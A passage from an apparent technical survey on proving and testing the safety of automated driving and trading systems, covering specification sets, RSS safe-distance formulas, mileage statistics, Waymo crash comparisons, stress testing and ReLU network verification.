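The best-known real example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. As Wang and Saxena recount, US share prices fell by about 9%, losing nearly $1 trillion in value, and recovered within the hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the crash to a mutual fund's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts on the future value of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the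 price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

The operator of the futures exchange disputed this explanation, noting that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing the same futures. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the following year. Economists who have studied the exchange's records still disagree about how much his orders mattered, and some think they were very unlikely to have caused the crash. The market was already volatile and had few buy orders that afternoon, so a large legitimate sale could have started the fall without him.

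## Stating what a safe system must do

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification, and both parts of a specification, the allowed inputs and the required property, are hard to write.

### Which inputs to allow

Researchers who certify image networks usually start from one image $x$ and allow every pixel to change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$X_\epsilon=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i\}$$

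If $\epsilon$ is, for example, 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the set includes images in which every pixel is up to 8 steps lighter or darker, in a pattern calculated to mislead the network. An attacker beside the road cannot control each pixel, and one who had broken into the car's computer could, but would have no reason to keep the changes so small.

The set leaves out changes that are much more likely. A white sticker on a dark sign or raindrops on the lens alter only some of the pixels, but by far more than 8 steps. Small camera movements can also cause large changes. If a camera films a black post against a white wall and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels along the edges of the post change from 0 to 255. To include this shift, $\epsilon$ would have to be 255, and the set would then contain every possible image. The set also leaves out strategic behavior, such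 as a driver braking at an awkward moment, because it describes a single image and not a sequence of events.

By 2018, more than fifty papers on defending networks had limited how much an attacker could change an input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system where an attacker would be restricted to changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

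The pixel limit is still useful for research. It makes bounds on a network's output easier to calculate, and a network that fails within such a small set of changes clearly has a fault. A proof that it does not fail there is much weaker evidence that it would withstand real attackers.

A geometric specification describes the physical change instead. If the camera may tilt by up to 2 degrees, the allowed images are $\{T_\theta(x) : |\theta|\le 2^\circ\}$, where $T_\theta$ rotates the image by the angle $\theta$. Varying the single number $\theta$ generates the whole set, even though each rotation may change every pixel. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extended this to scenes whose parts move separately. One example is a machine with two linked arms, each at any angle within a few degrees. Each arm's picture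 rotates by its own angle, and the second arm also moves with the end of the first. From the ranges of the angles, the researchers calculated bounds on every pixel that enclose all the images the simulated camera could produce. Their test systems were simple machines with known parts. Applying this method to a street would require describing how every object might look and move, including unexpected objects.

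Generative models, which are networks trained to produce realistic images, can represent changes that are hard to describe by hand. The engineer chooses a range $Z$ of inputs to the model $G$, and the proof covers every image $G(z)$ with $z$ in $Z$. But Estornell and colleagues point out that because $G is learned, its images may not include everything the camera could record. If $G$ never produces an image of low sun on a wet road, for example, the proof doesn't cover that condition.

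For an opponent who acts through ordinary moves, engineers can limit the moves or the budget. On a road, $D$ might contain every way of driving that keeps another car's acceleration and braking within fixed bounds. In a market, it might contain every set of orders that would cost at most $B$ dollars if all of them traded:

$$D=\Big\{(p_j,s_j)_{j=1,2,\ldots} : \sum_j p_j s_j\le B\Big\}$$

Here $p_j$ is the price of order $j$ and $s_j$ is the number of shares. Goldblum and colleagues used a similar limit of $100,000 in their attack on price predictors. A proof for that budget does not cover an attacker with more money.

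Allowing for too much bad behavior by other road users is also a mistake, because no car can avoid a collision if all the vehicles around it close in at once. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn that many tests reject driving software for failing in situations that no control policy could handle. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast note that traffic would stop if a car assumed that a child was hiding behind every parked vehicle, ready to run out at the worst moment.

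Engineers therefore have to exclude some possibilities, and they may exclude the wrong ones. Li and colleagues describe normal conditions that exclude malicious attacks and temporary construction sites. A certificate limited to those conditions would not have covered the failures of Waymo's cars at construction sites.

### Why perception lacks a specification

The property can be even harder to write than the set of inputs. "Recognise every pedestrian" means that the network must report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. Writing this as a formula requires a rule that decides from pixel values whether an image shows a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that rule, so engineers train networks on labelled examples instead.

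"Stay at least 20 metres behind the car ahead" is much easier, because it concerns positions, not pixels. If $x_f(t)$ is the position of the front car's rear bumper at time $t$ and $x_r(t)$ that of the rear car's front bumper, the property is

$$x_f(t)-x_r(t)\ge 20\quad\text{for all } t$$

A limit on how large perception errors can be can partly connect the two. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of requiring a system to detect an object at a certain distance with a specified accuracy. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a *perception contract*, which specifies the true situations that each reading could correspond to. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. For example, if a measured gap of 50 metres may be wrong by up to 5 metres, the car behaves as though the gap were 45 metres. The paper proves that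 this keeps the system safe as long as the network's errors stay within the contract.

Someone still has to show that they do in every scene the car might meet. Missing a pedestrian also differs from misjudging a distance, because there is no reading to correct. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) therefore assigns a probability to detecting a hazard in each observation, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Repeated observations help less if the same mistake tends to recur.

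Many published guarantees leave this difficulty out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that only a small share of those behind safety guarantees concerned perception, while far more concerned the mathematical model.

### A formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines safe driving in terms of positions and speeds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules, such as not hitting the car ahead and not cutting in recklessly, and then defined the rules mathematically.

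For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate $B$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond and may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime, so it covers at most $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of at most $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b$ and covers at most a further $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b$ before it stops. The front car covers $v_f^2/2B$ before it stops, so the initial gap must be at least the rear car's maximum total distance minus the front car's.

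Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. Then

$$d_{\min}=15+0.25+120.125-56.25\approx 79\text{ metres}$$

Changing one assumption at a time changes the required gap:

| Assumption | Original value | New value | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
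| Longest response time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 103 m |
| Rear car's greatest acceleration while responding | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 83 m |
| Rear car's weakest braking | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| Front car's hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 90 m |

If the rear car kept the original 79 metres and the front car braked at 10 m/s², the proof would no longer apply. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. This braking rate is slightly more than 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can.

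The formula needs a rule about when to brake. While the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the rule does not restrict the car. Once the gap is no longer safe, the car must start braking within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first stops being safe, and braking as the rule requires from then on is enough to avoid the collision. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, emphasises that the rule reduces a question about the future to a condition that the car can check now.

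The proof also assumes that the front car does not reverse and that $b$ is smaller than $B$, meaning that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is guaranteed to. If the second condition fails, the formula can give too small a gap. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, but the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s² or more. The formula gives a required gap of zero because the rear car's stopping distance is so much shorter. But the rear car responds half a second late, so it would need a gap of about 1.9 metres to avoid hitting the front car before either has stopped. Koopman and colleagues found this kind of case while checking the formula and added a second formula to cover it.

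### Objections to RSS

RSS assumes that the true positions and speeds are known. Koopman and colleagues, in a joint project with Mobileye's owner Intel, point out that a run of bad sensor readings is always possible and could cause a crash. RSS's inventors propose using at least two independent sensing systems. They claim that this could limit fatal errors to one in a billion hours of driving, and that checking the sensors would take only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. If two independent systems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, they fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But this calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, and an attacker can look for a scene that defeats both.

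Caution also reduces the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps a 79-metre gap at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,280 cars an hour. Under the common two-second rule, it would carry about 1,660. If $B$ were unlimited, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between dry and icy roads.

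A single set of values cannot suit every road. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car could brake. They propose dividing the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, into many smaller sets of conditions and calculating a safe gap for each. The proof then holds within each set, but the car must still identify its conditions correctly. A car that mistakes ice for dry road could still follow much too closely.

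Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tested a less cautious formula on 6,146 episodes of car-following recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near crashes. Their formula uses the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, instead of its greatest possible acceleration, and adds a small gap for when the cars are at rest. Simulated cars drove faster and closer together with the new formula than with the original, and RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. At a steady speed, the change cuts the 79 metres in the example to about 71, not counting the added gap. The original proof does not cover this shorter distance, because the car might begin to accelerate during its response time.

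Covering all of driving would take many such formulas, because each one applies to a particular situation, such as following, merging or crossing, and needs its own proof. Hasuo thinks a complete set would take an enormous effort but argues that the work is worthwhile because a proved rule remains valid. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports formal verification of the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

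RSS also guarantees only that a car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. The proof holds even if a hostile driver ahead brakes at the worst moment, provided they brake at no more than $B$. But if the same driver cuts in recklessly and causes an unavoidable collision, the automated car has still followed the rules. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that the rules can also give problematic answers about blame when a vehicle departs from the prescribed response in a way that helps other road users.

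### What a trading firm can promise

Some limits on a trading program are easy to state because they concern only its own orders. For example, the program may send at most 100 orders in any second, or hold at most 1,000 shares. The limit on shares must also count open buy orders. If the program holds 600 shares and has open orders to buy 500 more, it could end up with 1,100 without sending another order. If $q$ is the number of shares it holds, $u$ the number in open buy orders and $Q$ the limit, the property is $q+u\le Q$. A separate program can check this before each new order.

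A loss limit is just as easy to state but much harder to guarantee, because losses also depend on prices. Suppose a firm holds 1,000 shares at $100 each and wants to lose no more than $3,000. It could set its program to sell at $97, which works if the price falls gradually and enough buyers remain. But if bad news arrives overnight and the first trade in the morning is at $90, nobody is buying at $97 and the firm loses $10,000.

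The firm can prevent this only by holding fewer shares beforehand. If the price can jump by at most $J$ before the firm sells, and the firm can afford to lose $L$, it must keep

$$q\,J\le L$$

With $J=\$10$ and $L=\$3{,}000$, the firm can hold at most 300 shares. The largest jump $J$ is an assumption about the rest of the market, like the front car's hardest braking in RSS. Either assumption can turn out to be too low. The only completely safe value of $J$ is the full price of $100, which would limit the firm to 30 shares. A trader who has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later has no completely safe limit, because the price can rise without bound.

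Profit is easy to define, but a trading program can't guarantee it if $D$ allows prices to move against the program after it trades, because some sequence of prices would then make every purchase a loss. A program could avoid these losses by never trading, but it would then be useless.

A requirement that a trading program not contribute to a crash is difficult even to state, because it depends on what prices would have done without the program. This is hard to establish even afterwards, and Navinder Sarao's part in the 2010 flash crash is still disputed. A firm can limit its share of trading instead, but staying within that limit doesn't ensure that its program won't contribute to a crash. A certificate that one mutual fund's selling program would stay below 9% of trading on the day of the flash crash would have been correct, yet US regulators traced the crash to that program.

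## Why testing cannot establish worst-case safety

Developers judge driving software mainly by testing it, on roads and in simulators. Tests can show how often a system fails in conditions like those tested, but a car in traffic can encounter too many situations to test them all.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and the failures are independent. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then about $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$ if

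$$e^{-\lambda n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, compared this requirement with the record of human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, which makes $n$ about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during those miles, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

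The distance depends heavily on what the developer wants to show and on how common the failure is:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

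The mileage in the last row gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars caused only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same test would take 215 billion miles. If they caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer than human drivers.

Some engineers want a stricter standard than human driving. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at about one failure per 100 million hours and considers this unachievable with current AI components. A fleet driving at 25 mph would need to cover about 7.5 billion miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

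### What a large fleet has shown

Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows below follow from its published differences and percentages:

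| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Airbag deployed in a head-on collision | 9 | 13 | Not statistically significant |

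Chance cannot explain the largest differences. A 95% confidence interval around three serious crashes extends to about nine, less than a sixth of the expected 58. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. The comparison has weaknesses. Police never hear of many human crashes, so Waymo must estimate how many injuries go unreported. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drove only on urban roads mapped in advance. Even so, the data are strong evidence that this fleet injures fewer people than average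 human drivers do on similar streets.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few to show whether its software kills fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It also offers indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

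Software updates can change $\lambda$, which the formula assumes is constant. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because, it says, dividing them would leave too few miles in each group. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it provides little evidence about the newest release. Waymo's total and Quartz's figure of just over 220 million miles by March 2026 imply that the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week that spring. At that pace, one release would have to stay in use for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

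Suppose instead that a new release made serious crashes five times as frequent. After five weeks, or 20 million miles, the fleet would probably have had only one more serious crash. The combined rate would still be about 93% below the human rate, so nobody could detect the problem from it. Waymo therefore uses separate tests and a safety case, rather than these statistics, to approve each release.

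### Why an opponent breaks the calculation

Mileage measures how often a car fails in the mix of situations that it happens to meet. If $F$ is the set of situations that make it fail, and $Q$ is the distribution of situations in ordinary traffic, the measured rate is $Q(F)$. An attacker changes the distribution to some $Q'$. If the attacker could make no situation more than $k$ times as common as before, the developer could still claim that

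$$Q'(F)\le k\,Q(F)$$

With $k=10$, a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would become 10.9. But someone who can create a chosen situation at will is not restricted to a small $k$.

If ordinary traffic triggered a failure once in a billion miles, Waymo's whole fleet would have had only about a 24% chance of encountering it by June 2026. A driver who knew how to create the conditions for the failure could trigger it every time. If someone did so once in every 10 million miles the fleet drove, and each failure killed one person, the death rate would be about nine times the rate for human drivers. Similarly, ordinary use of KataGo had not revealed the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found by training an attacker.

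### Too many situations to try

A simulator cannot test every situation a car might face. Three nearby cars, each with a position along the road, a position across it, a speed and an acceleration, give twelve variables. Ten values for each make $10^{12}$ cases. A simulator that ran a thousand cases a second would need about 32 years, and adding a fourth car would raise this to more than 300,000 years. The grid would still miss any failure between its points and leave out everything the other drivers might do after the first moment.

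Testers usually save effort by assuming that a car that passes a hard test would also pass easier ones. For instance, if it copes with a vehicle cutting in 20 metres ahead, they skip the test at 30 metres. Li and colleagues call this property *rationality*. A second assumption, *determinacy*, is that a car that completes a manoeuvre from its starting point could also complete it from any point along the way. The researchers tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. For such an autopilot, passing at 20 metres does not prove that it would pass at 30.

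### Estimating how often rare crashes happen

Random simulation wastes most of its effort on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability of a drive $x$ in ordinary traffic, $A(x)$ its probability in the altered traffic, and $\ell(x)$ equal 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. After $n$ drives from the altered traffic, the estimated crash rate is

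$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i)\,\frac{Q(x_i)}{A(x_i)}$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. The true rate is one crash in a million drives. A tester makes the cut-in happen on half of 10,000 simulated drives and sees 50 crashes. To correct for the more frequent cut-ins, the tester weights each crash by $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimated rate is $50\times0.0002/10{,}000$, or one in a million. Simulation at the normal cut-in rate would take about 50 million drives to produce 50 crashes.

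The method works less well for failures that the tester did not anticipate. Suppose the same car also crashes on one in 100,000 drives without a cut-in. The test includes 5,000 such drives, so it has about a 95% chance of missing this fault. If it did, the tester would report a rate of about one in a million when the true rate was eleven times as high. The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average over repeated tests, but most tests would greatly underestimate the crash rate.

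Deciding which events to make more frequent is difficult when many cars interact over many seconds. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding cars to make that choice. Most moments in traffic don't affect whether a crash occurs, so they provide little information for ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers removed those moments from the training data and connected the dangerous ones that remained. A test vehicle then meets more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Liu, one of the method's developers, reports in a poster that it makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. At that rate, a measurement that would take 8.8 billion ordinary simulated miles would take between 88,000 and 8.8 million. The team also drove a real car on a highway track and an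 urban track while software added virtual traffic around it.

The gain in efficiency does not make it easier to show that there are no failures. Let $w$ be the largest value of $Q(x)/A(x)$ over all drives. If $n$ altered drives produce no crash, the crash rate in the altered traffic is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so the rate in ordinary traffic is below about $3w/n$. Because the probabilities in $Q$ and in $A$ each add up to 1, $w$ is at least 1, so this limit is never lower than the limit of about $3/n$ from $n$ ordinary drives without a crash. In the cut-in example, $w$ is about 2, which makes the limit about twice as high.

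### Searching for likely failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treated the search as a reinforcement learning problem. The learner chooses a disturbance $d_t$ at each moment, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's step, and tries to reach a failure while keeping the following sum as high as possible:

$$\sum_t \ln p(d_t\mid s_t)$$

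Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulation. A crash that needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 50, scores −11.7. One that needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in a million scores −13.8, so the search ranks the first higher. Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions between aircraft using a prototype warning system. He also described a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not, which developers could use to compare a new software release with the last one.

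*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and showed that a learner built on deep neural networks found likelier failures than an older tree search did, with less computation. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tended to return the same type of failure repeatedly, often one the car could not have avoided. They reduced both problems by building driving knowledge into the search.

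Unavoidable crashes are easy to generate in simulation. A car travelling at 15 m/s that responds within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 21.6 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, no driver could stop in time. A search rewarded only for causing collisions will find many such cases, but the developer cannot learn from them what to repair.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a generator to produce crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. It continually reassesses which nearby car poses the greatest threat and steers that car towards a collision. The researchers then run a model of a competent human driver, taken from United Nations rules for automated vehicles, in the same situation. If the model avoids the crash, they attribute the crash to the software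 being tested.

On recorded city traffic, the model driver could have avoided 88.7% of the generated crashes, about twice the share for the best rival generator. The share depended partly on the driver model: a Japanese model could have avoided 79.7% and one using the RSS rules 97.1%, while 73.8% were avoidable by all three. With no retraining of the generator, the main model's share fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. The roundabout figure may be low partly because the model drivers respond by braking, which helps less when cars approach from the side. These percentages describe the quality of the generated tests, not crash rates, and the tested software came from research projects rather than a carmaker.

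### When a search finds nothing

The conclusion that a developer can draw from a test without failures depends on the method:

| Method | What the developer can claim after no failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | An upper limit on the average failure rate in similar conditions |
| Importance sampling, with or without dense reinforcement learning | An upper limit on the average rate in the simulated traffic, no lower than ordinary simulated drives would give |
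| A grid of cases | The system passed at the tested points |
| Adaptive stress testing | This search did not reach a failure |
| Adversarial scenario generation | This generator did not cause a crash |

More computing power makes a search more persuasive, but the last two rows still don't put a limit on the failure rate. Part of the difficulty is knowing where to search. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) predict which situations are dangerous with a network trained on a substitute for the tested system. The substitute may fail in different situations, so they update the network as test results come in and draw a fraction $\epsilon$ of the tests at random from natural situations. The random tests guarantee that every failure will eventually be found, but this could take a very long time. If the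 network overlooks a failure with a natural probability of one in a billion, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, finding it through the random tests will take about 10 billion tests in total on average.

### Errors in the simulator

Running more simulations reduces the error due to chance but not the error in the simulator. In the cut-in example, suppose the simulator assumes that drivers cut in once in 10,000 drives, but real drivers do so once in 2,000. The estimated crash rate will then be about one-fifth of the true rate, however many drives are simulated. A simulator may also give the planning software a perfect list of the objects around the vehicle, and so leave out every crash that begins with a perception error.

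Testers who replay recorded traffic don't have to invent the other drivers' behaviour, but the recorded cars cannot respond to the car being tested. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original one did, the car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also make the tested car look safer than it is, because a recorded driver will never take advantage of its hesitation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, therefore use simulated drivers that interact with the tested car, but they acknowledge that human behaviour is hard to reproduce accurately. Their simulated traffic also takes its probabilities from natural driving, in which almost nobody is trying to make an automated car crash.

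### Testing a trading program on the past

Trading firms test a program by *backtesting*, which means replaying historical prices and calculating what the program would have earned. Backtesting has the same fault as replaying recorded traffic, because past prices do not react to the program's orders.

Suppose that in a backtest, a program buys 10,000 shares at a recorded price of $10.00 and later sells them at $10.05, for a profit of $500. In a real market, its buying might steadily raise the price by 10 cents, so that it pays $10.05 on average. If that effect faded before the program sold, and its selling then steadily lowered the price from $10.05 to $9.95, it would receive $10.00 on average and lose $500.

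Correcting for this effect can make a backtest more realistic, but the historical data still cannot show what a competitor would do after learning to predict the program's orders, because no trader in the data was responding to that program. Simulated traders do react to it, but the result then depends on how the designer expects them to behave.

Market history also provides much less test data than driving does. Ten years contain about 2,520 trading days. If a program never exceeded its loss limit on any of them, and the days were independent, the formula would show with 95% confidence only that it exceeds the limit less than once in about 840 trading days, or a little over three years. Trading days are not independent, because crises last for weeks and traders change their strategies, which weakens this evidence. Choosing the best of many programs weakens it further. If a firm tries 100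 worthless strategies, about five will pass a test that each has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

### The dispute over statistical evidence

Li, Sifakis and their colleagues doubt that large numbers of tests can establish safety. They accept that testing on public roads is necessary, but say it covers rare and complex incidents poorly. They also warn that many tests are too easy to be informative. If a car passes a green light without having to change speed, for example, the tester cannot tell whether the car judged the situation correctly or would have driven on regardless, so even a million such tests would add little. They conclude that nobody can currently obtain strong enough guarantees for an autopilot's essential properties, and recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start.

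Liu and colleagues argue for more statistical testing, though not for driving billions of ordinary miles. They note that modern driving software does not always respond the same way to the same situation, so a pass in a fixed scenario may not be repeatable. They also cite a study in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who looked only for unusual situations might miss most crashes. They propose a set of basic driving tests, followed by an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic.

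Carmakers still need to test on real roads, even with simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for reducing the test mileage that carmakers need under an international safety standard. The review found that every method had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and that none could fully replace road testing.

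Liu and colleagues are right that a crash rate is the best way to judge whether a fleet reduces harm overall, and Waymo's injury figures show that such evidence can be convincing. Li and colleagues have the stronger argument about the worst case, because an average rate doesn't limit what an opponent can do. Their recommendation would help, since one hard test of a rational autopilot could replace many easier ones. But testing alone couldn't confirm that an autopilot was rational, because there would again be too many cases to try. A developer would have to confirm it through the autopilot's design or a mathematical proof.

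## Proving properties of a neural network

A test runs a network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs, so it can cover infinitely many in a finite number of steps. Suppose the required property is that $F(x)>0$ for every input $x$ in a region $X$. For a classifier, $F$ might be the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. The verifier calculates a number $L$ that is provably no greater than $F(x)$ anywhere in $X$. If $L$ is positive, the property holds throughout $X$. If it isn't, either the network violates the property or the bound is too loose, and the verifier must calculate further to determine which.

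### Networks made of linear pieces

Verification research has concentrated on networks of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and a constant to get a number $z$, and then outputs

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

The neuron is "on" when $z$ is positive and outputs $z$. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Once the verifier knows which neurons are on, the network reduces to one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear limits, can quickly find the formula's lowest value.

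Proving properties of a neural network is difficult because its neurons can be on or off in so many combinations. In a network where each of $n$ inputs ranges between −1 and 1 and has its own neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$, each neuron can be on or off regardless of the others. The $n$ neurons therefore have $2^n$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on solvers that consider each combination separately.

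Real networks usually have far fewer combinations within a given region, because neurons share inputs and many are *stable*, meaning they stay on or stay off throughout the region. Only unstable neurons add cases. Shrinking the region tends to make more neurons stable, which is one reason proofs about tiny changes to an image are easier than proofs about large ones.

How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its output. If $z$ is always positive, a single stable neuron can pass it on. The same value is also equal to

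$$c+\text{ReLU}(z-c)-\text{ReLU}(c-z)$$

for any constant $c$. If $c$ lies inside the range of $z$, this version has two unstable neurons and computes exactly the same thing. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems in which a program rewrites networks in this spirit, making stable neurons unstable without changing what the network does. A simple verifier solved only 43% of those problems, although the best ones solved them all.

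### What NP-completeness means here

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification determines whether any input within given linear limits makes the network's output break a linear requirement. Running the network on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is valid, but no known method can always find a counterexample or rule one out quickly.

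A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check this condition:

$$\text{ReLU}(c-a-b)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the condition fails}\\ 0 & \text{if it holds}\end{cases}$$

The sum of one such neuron per condition counts the failed conditions. The network also has to exclude values between 0 and 1, and $x-\text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ does this because it equals zero only when $x$ is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

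The theorem is about the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. The 2026 contest for verification tools included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, which allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations of values. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network. The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown". Such a verifier can be fast on every network, but it will fail to prove some true properties.

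### A small network by hand

Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ is never more than 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y\le1.5$.

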